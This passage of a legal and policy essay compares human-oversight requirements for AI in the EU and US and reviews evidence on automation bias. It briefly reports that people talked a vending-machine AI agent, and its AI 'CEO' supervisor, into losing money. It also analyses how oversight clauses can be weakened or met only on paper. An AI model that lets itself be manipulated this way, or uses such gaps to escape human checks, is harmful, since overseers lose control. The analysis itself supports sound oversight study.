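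The provider must design oversight measures and explain them, but Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act does not clearly require the deployer to implement them. This seems overstated, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, Article 13 requires those instructions to include the oversight measures, and Article 26(3) refers to deployers "implementing" them. Their concern about information is stronger. The provider of an agent often builds it on another company's model, and they doubt that the Act requires the model's developer to disclose enough for anyone to oversee the agent properly.

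In one of their examples, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic tried again with newer models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent that acted as "CEO", and performance in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The newer models may explain more of the improvement than the AI CEO does, so the trial is weak evidence either way. But it suggests that people who can talk an agent into a bad decision may get that decision past its AI supervisor too.

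Other writers think the Act copes better with agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the legislature deliberately defined an AI system by what it does, so that the definition would not need constant updating. The definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to outputs that influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent meets every part of it. The European Commission also describes the existing definitions as "sufficient to cover AI agents" in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, although it adds that its thinking is preliminary.

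The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Nannini and colleagues focus mainly on whether the Act applies to agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues also think it applies to most of them. The harder question is whether a provider can comply. Nannini and colleagues themselves conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

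If they are right, companies may not sell such an agent for high-risk purposes. The difficulty of human oversight doesn't entitle them to use an AI overseer instead. To sell the agent lawfully, a provider would have to slow it down, make it wait for approval before irreversible steps, or confine it to tasks that a person can follow. Gardhouse and colleagues note that such measures are costly and can defeat the purpose of using an agent. That is a serious argument for amending Article 14, but not a reason for a court to read the article differently.

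### When the Court of Justice widened "decision"

EU courts sometimes stretch a word's meaning to fit automation. The best example concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies. It limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, except where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

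In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a woman credit after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly because it reasoned that a narrow reading would leave a gap in protection. The lender usually can't explain the score, and the agency that can explain it would not have to, because it would not have made the decision.

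Baum and Laux cite the case to show that their causal categories do not settle what legally counts as a decision. A loan officer who must sign each refusal is a gate in their scheme, but the Court was willing to treat the score that such an officer followed as the decision.

The Court, like NHTSA when it called Google's software a driver, gave an old word a meaning that suited an automated process. But NHTSA's reading helped a company get past some requirements written for humans, while the Court's stopped companies from avoiding a protection by dividing the work between them.

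A company might still use the Court's method to argue for an AI overseer. The purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and if an AI overseer caught more errors than a person, a reading that allowed it would arguably serve that purpose better. But the Court uses purpose to choose among meanings that the words can bear, and while "decision" can cover a credit score, "natural persons" cannot cover a program. *SCHUFA* is more relevant to the word "effectively", because it suggests, without establishing, that the Court would look unfavourably on an overseer who nearly always follows the system's recommendation.

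### One AI screens job applicants and another checks it

Suppose a retailer in the EU receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs in January 2028. One AI agent, the screener, scores the applicants and sends the rejections. A second agent, the reviewer, comes from another vendor and checks the scores for mistakes and signs of discrimination. The retailer wants to treat the reviewer as the overseer that the Act requires.

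The screener is high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines put tools that rank applicants in this class even if recruiters can override the ranking, because it is a main input to the decision. The Act exempts some systems that perform minor tasks, but not those that profile people, and scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling.

The reviewer is also part of the high-risk system. Under the draft guidelines, several AI systems, including agents that work together, count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The retailer has therefore made the high-risk system larger, and a human must now oversee both agents. The exemption for tools that detect deviations from earlier patterns of decisions does not fit this case, because it is for checks on an assessment that a human has already completed, and here the screener made the assessment.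 A court could disagree with the guidelines, which are only a draft, but on this point they follow the text of the Act closely.

If the retailer built the arrangement itself from general-purpose agents, it may also have become the provider. Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it.

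So the retailer needs at least one human overseer. It has several ways of using her:

| Arrangement | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves the rejections and no human is involved | Breach | Solely automated, so lawful only under an exception |
| A recruiter watches a dashboard and can stop the screener or reverse a result, but rejections go out by default | May comply, if she can understand and correct individual results | Still solely automated for applicants whose cases she never considers |
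| A recruiter decides the cases on which the two agents disagree | Probably complies, if she can also check the others and stop the system | Still solely automated for applicants on whom the agents agree |
| A recruiter decides every case, with the application and both agents' comments in front of her | Complies, if she has enough time, training and authority | Probably not solely automated, unless she merely follows the score |

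Having the recruiter decide only the disagreements is likely to be popular because it saves so much time. Suppose the screener proposes 1,900 rejections and the reviewer disagrees with 150. At four minutes each, the recruiter needs ten hours for those 150 instead of about 127 hours for all 1,900, but no human considers the other 1,750 rejections.

The agents' agreement on those 1,750 is only modest evidence that the rejections are right. If both vendors built on the same underlying model, the agents may make the same mistakes. The recruiter could check a random sample, but if she read 100 of the unflagged rejections and found nothing wrong, up to about 3 percent of the 1,750, or roughly 50 people, could still have been wrongly rejected. That might be good oversight under Article 14, which aims to minimize risk rather than eliminate it, but the 1,750 applicants still wouldn't get a human decision.

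For them, the retailer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. It could argue that automated screening is necessary for entering into employment contracts. The EU's data protection authorities have accepted that it may be for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. The argument is weaker with 2,000, because 127 hours is about three weeks' work for one recruiter. Even if the exception applies, a rejected applicant can ask for human intervention, which the reviewer agent cannot provide.

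*SCHUFA* also limits what the retailer gains by having a recruiter sign every rejection. Suppose an outside recruitment firm runs the screener and sends the retailer a list of scores, and the recruiter interviews the top 60 without looking further. The firm's score would probably count as the decision, since these facts are close to those in *SCHUFA*. Similarly, the European Commission's draft treats background checks on applicants as materially influencing the outcome where human review is formally part of the process but the system's output largely determines who advances.

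Whichever arrangement the retailer chooses, Article 26 requires it to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. The Act also lets member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favorable to workers, so a country could try to use that provision to require that a human decide every rejection.

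## How much room do US human-oversight clauses leave?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its human-oversight clauses are in state statutes, state regulations and the federal executive branch's instructions to itself. The five discussed here cover medical treatment, decisions such as hiring and lending, federal agencies' use of AI, and the use of force. Each contains the word "human" or names a licensed professional, so an AI overseer would not satisfy any of them as written. But they differ in how much the human has to do and in who can rewrite them.

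### Medical necessity in California

Health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Under an older provision of California's Health and Safety Code, "no individual" other than a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional could deny a request on this ground. This left a gap for software, which is not an individual. Stephen Thaler lost his patent case because the court read "individual" to mean a human, and an insurer could have used the same reading to argue that the provision did not stop an algorithm from issuing a denial.

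The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) closed the gap by providing that an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or competent licensed professional may determine whether care is necessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *California's “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*.

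Only the legislature can remove this requirement. The two state departments that supervise health plans and insurers could issue guidance, for example on which records the clinician has to read, but neither could treat software as a licensed physician. Even if the legislature licensed software as a health professional, which the federal bill on AI prescribing would leave to the states, it would still have to repeal the ban on denials by AI tools.

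The law may leave some room for automatic approvals. The ban covers denying, delaying and modifying care, so an insurer could argue that software may approve a request by itself. But an approval also determines that care is necessary, and Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* describes the law as requiring a qualified professional to make the decision. The law's purpose supports the insurer's argument. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, expressed concern in a California State Senate press release about "erroneous or biased decisions on medical treatment", and patients have much less to fear from a mistaken approval than from a mistaken denial.

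### Human review in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law applies when an automated tool "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on November 20.

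According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a person who receives an adverse decision may ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, if this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer looks at the decision only if someone asks, and only after it has taken effect, so in Baum and Laux's terms the reviewer is not a gate and not quite a switch.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the state's attorney general must adopt rules by January 1 on consumers' rights and on disclosures after an adverse decision, and may adopt rules on the rest of the law. The legislature also indicated that it would like rules on what "materially influence" means, with presumptions and examples.

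The attorney general can therefore decide much of what makes a review meaningful, such as whether the reviewer must see the original application or only the software's summary. A rule that let another AI system do the review would contradict the statute's word "human". The phrase "commercially reasonable" may matter more. Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 applicants a month, one in ten asks for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take about 330 hours a month, or roughly two full-time employees. That seems a reasonable cost for a large bank, but a small online lender might claim that it isn't, and its applicants would then get no human review.

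The attorney general's department released an interim draft of the rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several provisions went beyond the statute, and asked the department to narrow its presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other consumer organizations in asking for stronger rules. Crenshaw expected the final version only shortly before the law takes effect.

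He was also unhappy with the department's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", because it does not bind the attorney general later. Choosing which violations to pursue is a second way to change what the clause requires in practice. The attorney general writes the rules and is the only one who can enforce them, since consumers can't sue companies under the law. A company can challenge overly strict rules in court, but a rejected applicant has no easy way to bring the matter before a judge if the rules accept a token review or the attorney general doesn't act against one.

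### "Human involvement" in California's privacy rules

By contrast, California's privacy regulations on automated decisions don't apply when a company has a person properly make the decision.

The regulations define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The National Law Review explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a human to count as involved, that person must meet three conditions:

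- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

This test is fairly demanding. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on a list of names without reading anything else would fail the second condition. A company that meets all three conditions avoids the compliance duties, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out. A company that doesn't must generally let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law.

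The California Privacy Protection Agency has already narrowed its definition once. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making, meaning that its output was a key factor in a person's decision. The agency dropped this part after public comment. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that people could now opt out only where software fully replaced a human's judgment.

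The change would determine the outcome of a case like *SCHUFA*, the German credit-score dispute. Suppose a loan officer in California reads each file, understands the score, has the authority to ignore it and nearly always follows it. Under the 2024 draft, the score would have been a key factor, and the rules would have applied. Under the final text, the officer probably counts as human involvement, so the rules would not apply. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" more broadly to cover such a score, without any change in the legislation, while the California agency narrowed its own definition by rewriting it.

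The agency could do this because the statute required it to write rules on access and opt-out rights for automated decisions but did not define the technology. Zweifel-Keegan describes the statutory provision as essentially a placeholder. The agency can change the definition again if it publishes a proposal, takes comments and gets approval from the state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks new regulations for legal defects. The legislature could override the agency, but its route is harder in one respect, because the 2020 ballot initiative that strengthened California's privacy law allows the legislature to amend the law only in ways that further the initiative's purpose.

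If the agency amended the definition to count a check by a second AI system as human involvement, it would have to explain why a decision made by two programs is not "automated decisionmaking", the statute's phrase. It has much more freedom to change what the human must do, and could drop the duty to look at information beyond the software's output.

### How state courts would review a new definition

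*Loper Bright* and *Kisor* interpret federal law and do not bind state courts reviewing state agencies. Each state has its own rules on deference, and California's are more favorable to an agency that has regulated under delegated power.

In *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the leading California case on how courts review agency rules, the California Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of rule. When the legislature has delegated lawmaking power to an agency, a court asks only whether the regulation is within that power and reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. When an agency merely interprets a statute, the court decides the meaning for itself and gives the agency's view as much weight as the circumstances justify, much as federal courts do under *Skidmore*. The definition of automated decision-making technology belongs mostly to the first kind, so a company or consumer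 group would find it hard to challenge a new version.

Colorado's courts defer less to agencies on what a statute means. In *Nieto v. Clark's Market* (2021), a case about unpaid vacation pay, the Colorado Supreme Court declined to adopt any rule that would make judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute over a better one. Colorado had rejected the *Chevron* approach three years before the US Supreme Court did. The attorney general still has delegated power to write rules, and a court would normally presume that they are valid. But a Colorado judge would decide independently what "materially influence" means, and would strike down the rule if Crenshaw is right that the draft goes beyond the statute.

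The two states also treat informal interpretations differently. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court refused to give effect to a labor agency's written policy on overtime because the policy applied generally and had not gone through public notice and comment. California agencies can still advise a particular company about its own situation, but if an agency announced a general reading of "human involvement" on its website, a court might disregard that reading. Colorado, like the federal government, lets agencies issue interpretive rules without notice and comment, as long as the agencies don't treat the rules as binding.

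Formal rules in Colorado also expire unless the legislature votes to keep them. If the attorney general adopts the AI rules this December, they will expire in May 2028 without such a vote. The legislature usually extends nearly all rules in a single annual bill, so the requirement is rarely an obstacle, but it gives opponents of a particular rule another chance to defeat it.

| | California's privacy agency | Colorado's attorney general |
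|---|---|---|
| Does the statute require a human? | No, the agency's regulation brings in "human involvement" | Yes, after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable |
| Can the rule-writer change what the human must do? | Yes, by regulation | Yes, by regulation |
| How would a court treat the new rule? | Uphold it if it is within the delegated power and reasonably necessary | Presume it valid, but read the statute independently |
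| Can an informal interpretation apply to everyone? | Not without notice and comment | Yes, but it does not bind anyone |

### Federal agencies and "suitable" oversight

For most civilian federal agencies, the main human-oversight clause is in a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies carry out the president's policies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things like housing and credit. The White House still cited the memorandum as current guidance in June 2026.

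Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". The memorandum doesn't define "suitable", so each agency largely decides for itself. According to a footnote, some safety mechanisms have to act before a person could approve them, such as software that shuts a valve when it detects a gas leak, but the agency must still work out what oversight is appropriate. Agencies must also, "when appropriate", give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

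An agency can also avoid these practices without reading "suitable" loosely. Its chief AI officer may waive any of them for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, reconsider it every year and normally publish a summary. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt if the officer certifies them, but they must still follow the practices where practicable.

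OMB can rewrite the whole memorandum, as it did in 2025, when it replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2024. The earlier memorandum required agencies to let people opt out of certain AI functions in favor of a human, where practicable, and to identify decisions that an AI system must not make without additional human oversight. Neither duty is among the seven minimum practices in the new version. People dealing with federal agencies thus lost a conditional right to a human about a year after OMB created it, and the change did not require a vote in Congress.

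Calling this a right overstates it, however, because Vought's memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. Someone who loses a federal benefit can sue under the law that governs the benefit, and may have a good case if that law requires a human official. But a judge is unlikely to overturn the decision just because the agency's oversight was not "suitable". Courts sometimes make agencies follow their own procedures, particularly binding regulations meant to protect individuals, but an internal memorandum that disclaims any such rights gives a plaintiff little legal support.

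Congress has some influence because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind and update it every two years. When a commenter questioned OMB's power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the 2024 rules, OMB (2024) cited the act among its sources of authority. So OMB could not abandon the subject, but the act leaves the strength of any human-oversight clause almost entirely to OMB.

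### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons

M-25-21 doesn't apply to national security systems. For weapons, the main clause is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War). Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

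In 2012 the department defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version of the directive omits the word "human". This probably doesn't loosen the policy, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and the standard itself still refers to human judgment. If the department ever defined "operator" to include software, a weapon controlled by an AI "operator" would no longer count as autonomous.

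The word "appropriate" leaves far more room. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for revising the directive without resolving its 2012 ambiguities. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the phrase has no formal definition, and US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may be able to exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where and for how long a weapon may operate and what it may attack.

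Instead, the directive relies on review by senior officials. Three of them must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve again before the military fields them. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". The general policy on human judgment still applies, but the waiver removes the main procedure for checking that a weapon complies.

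The department could also loosen oversight by changing a less prominent definition. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from senior review, if it engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as, in the directive's example, a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. If the department decided that it may, or that "any tank in this valley" is a specific group, more weapons could be exempt from review without any change to the words "human judgment" and "operator".

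On June 5 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. The deadline was September 3, and the department does not appear to have published an update by early December. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which suggests some human authority will remain, but it doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment or require the department to keep it.

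Nobody outside the government could easily challenge a weaker version in court. By its own terms, the president's memorandum creates no enforceable rights, and a plaintiff would struggle to show a personal injury from a change in weapons policy. Judges are also reluctant to review military decisions. Congress is a more realistic check. Since the 2024 defense authorization act, the secretary has had to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and a bill in Congress sets the same deadline for reporting waivers.

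A supplier's contract can impose a separate limit, at least for a time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon retaliated earlier this year after Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cannot rewrite such a term by itself, as it can the directive, but it can look for another supplier. The June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on.

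### Which clause is easiest to change?

The table ranks the clauses from hardest to easiest to change. It concerns formal power and does not predict what anyone will do.

| Clause | Who could remove the human? | Who could reduce what the human does? | What would a court check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 | The legislature | Mostly the legislature | Whether the insurer followed the statute |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The legislature | The attorney general, by rule | Whether the rule fits the statute |
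| California's privacy regulations | The privacy agency by rulemaking, within the statute's limits | The same agency, by rulemaking | Whether the agency stayed within its delegated power |
| OMB's M-25-21 | OMB, or an agency's chief AI officer for one system | Each agency, by deciding what is "suitable" | Very little |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | The department, by deciding what is "appropriate" | Almost nothing |

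The last two are close in rank. Directive 3000.09 comes last because Congress requires OMB to have a memorandum on AI but does not appear to require the Pentagon to keep this directive. One could argue for the reverse order because an agency official can waive M-25-21's oversight requirement itself, while a waiver under the directive lifts only the review.

The flexible words also tend to appear in the clauses that are easiest to amend. An agency that can decide what "suitable" or "appropriate" means may never need to amend the text. SB 1120 is specific and hard to amend, so an insurer that wants software to deny claims has to persuade the legislature to change it.

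How long these clauses have lasted doesn't closely match the ranking. Colorado's statute should have been one of the more durable, but the legislature replaced the 2024 version within two years. The Pentagon has been free to drop "appropriate levels of human judgment" at any time since 2012 and has kept it under presidents of both parties. The likely reason is that the clauses burden different people. Colorado's law imposed duties on companies, which lobbied against it. Military commanders have their own reasons to want control over their weapons, and the Pentagon's phrase is vague enough to have restricted them little so far.

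Congress could make the Pentagon's clause much harder to change by putting it in a statute. The department could then still interpret "appropriate", but it could no longer remove the requirement for human judgment. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons this year.

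## Does keeping a human in the role protect anyone?

Most laws that require a human are based on the assumption that the human makes the outcome safer or fairer. How to test this depends on the human's job. If a law requires a person to perform the task, as New York's Take the Wheel Act would for vehicles for hire, a useful test compares a person working alone with a machine working alone. If a law requires a person to oversee the machine, a useful test compares the machine with and without its overseer. Few studies of oversight make this second comparison. Most compare how people perform with and without AI advice, or with good and bad advice.

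Accuracy matters less where the law's aim is to give someone a human decision.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Much of the current skepticism about human oversight goes back to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green sorted 41 policy documents from around the world, mostly laws and bills, by what they require of the human. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that an official must have discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful".

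Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and they often don't. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. People are supposed to provide "meaningful" oversight by understanding the algorithm and weighing all the other information, but in experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persisted after training.

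Green relied on existing experiments, some his own, and did not test any of the 41 policies. Most of those experiments involved risk scores and similar predictions, and they predate today's AI models. He also mentions a counterexample, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

Some of Green's evidence also supports limiting the human, as when judges make a good risk score worse by overriding it, and some supports getting rid of the software, as when police believe a bad face match. Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone, so he would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, similarly urges policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

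### What people do when the AI is wrong

Many of the controlled studies come from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Consulting ChatGPT's suggestions was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had planted errors in the suggestions given to half of the doctors, in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

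So wrong advice does harm even when nobody has to follow it, and a short course doesn't prevent this. But the doctors didn't always follow the wrong advice. Those given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. If they did as well as the others on the three cases where the advice was sound, they were still right on about six in ten of those where it was flawed.

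The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below that baseline, while correct advice helped them greatly.

Radiologists seem just as vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

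Another mammography study tracked where the readers looked. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 to 39 percent, and they spent less time looking at the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This matters for laws that require the overseer to have access to the original material, because a person can have the whole image on the screen and still not examine the part that shows the cancer.

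In a 2024 radiology study, doctors were usually wrong when the AI's advice was wrong, even though the advice came with an explanation. With one type of explanation, their accuracy was 92.8 percent when the advice was correct and 23.6 percent when it was wrong, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. With another type, it was 85.3 percent and 26.1 percent.

These experiments measure how people react when an AI makes an error. The researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong, so the results don't show how often a real system errs. Someone overseeing an AI that errs once in a thousand cases has far fewer chances to be misled, but also less reason to stay alert.

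### Does the overseer add anything?

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, writes that automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance, and treats this as a failure of the requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act that overseers stay aware of such bias. The figure is real, but by itself it gives a misleading picture of the study it comes from.

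Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with AI help and once without, in random order, with a two-week break in between. Accuracy was 87.2 percent without the AI and 96.4 percent with it.

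Clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 AI-assisted readings. In 132 of these (45.5 percent), the clinician had been right without help and was wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. But in 833 other readings, the AI's help corrected a wrong answer. Automation bias made up a large share of the errors partly because the AI had removed most of the others.

Some of the 132 may not be bias. The clinicians also switched from a wrong answer to a right one, against a mistaken AI's advice, in 0.8 percent of readings, and the advice can hardly explain those switches. People are somewhat inconsistent when they read a difficult scan twice, and the 45.5 percent includes some of that inconsistency.

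The published counts also let us compare the software alone with clinicians using it, which is the comparison relevant to an oversight law, although the study was not designed for it. The software alone was right about 91 percent of the time, so having a clinician make the final decision cut the error rate from about 9 percent to less than 4. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still gave the right answer in two-thirds of readings, and they almost never rejected correct advice. Even clinicians with no sports-medicine training, who scored only 79 percent alone, did better with the AI than the software did by itself, reaching 95.5 percent. A person can therefore usefully oversee a system that is better at the task than she is, provided that the two make different mistakes.

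By contrast, in a trial published in 2024, doctors with access to a language model did much worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, which gave written cases to 50 physicians with training in family, internal or emergency medicine, about half of them still residents. Those who could use the model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, and those without it had a median of 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

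| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, 40 clinicians | 87% | About 91% | 96% |
| Written cases, 50 doctors | 74% | 16 points above the unaided doctors | 76% |
| Written cases, 44 AI-trained doctors | No data | No data | 85% with sound advice, 73% with errors in half the cases |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy" for the most demanding kind of effective oversight, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The knee-scan study found synergy and the 2024 trial did not. The comparison is imperfect, because the doctors in the 2024 trial used the model as a reference tool and nobody asked them to check its answers. Still, the two results show that a law requiring a human to make the final decision could reduce errors in one setting and add them in another.

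### When review helps

Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing about AI. In the knee-scan study, the AI misled specialists on an average of 1.6 of 200 scans each, and clinicians without sports-medicine training on 4.5. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, found that more advanced radiology training was very strongly protective, though it involved only about 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images. Training in AI may still help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they get such training or when the workflow makes them collaborate with the model.

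These results give some support to laws such as California's SB 1120, which requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is necessary. They give less support to the idea that an employer can train anyone to be an overseer in a short course.

Overseers also need enough time and motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people from psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The study included only four workshops and recorded participants' experience more than their accuracy, but it suggests that a duty to review every case may produce poor reviews if the employer doesn't also provide the time.

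A regulator can't tell whether oversight works just by asking the overseers. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the clinicians in their study afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

There is little evidence on how well human oversight works in real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews of the field mostly recommend remedies such as training and human review without assessing how well they work. None of the medical experiments above tested oversight under a legal mandate, where the overseer might face discipline for a mistake or have hundreds more cases to finish by a deadline.

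### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

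Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, partly to let the operator take control. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

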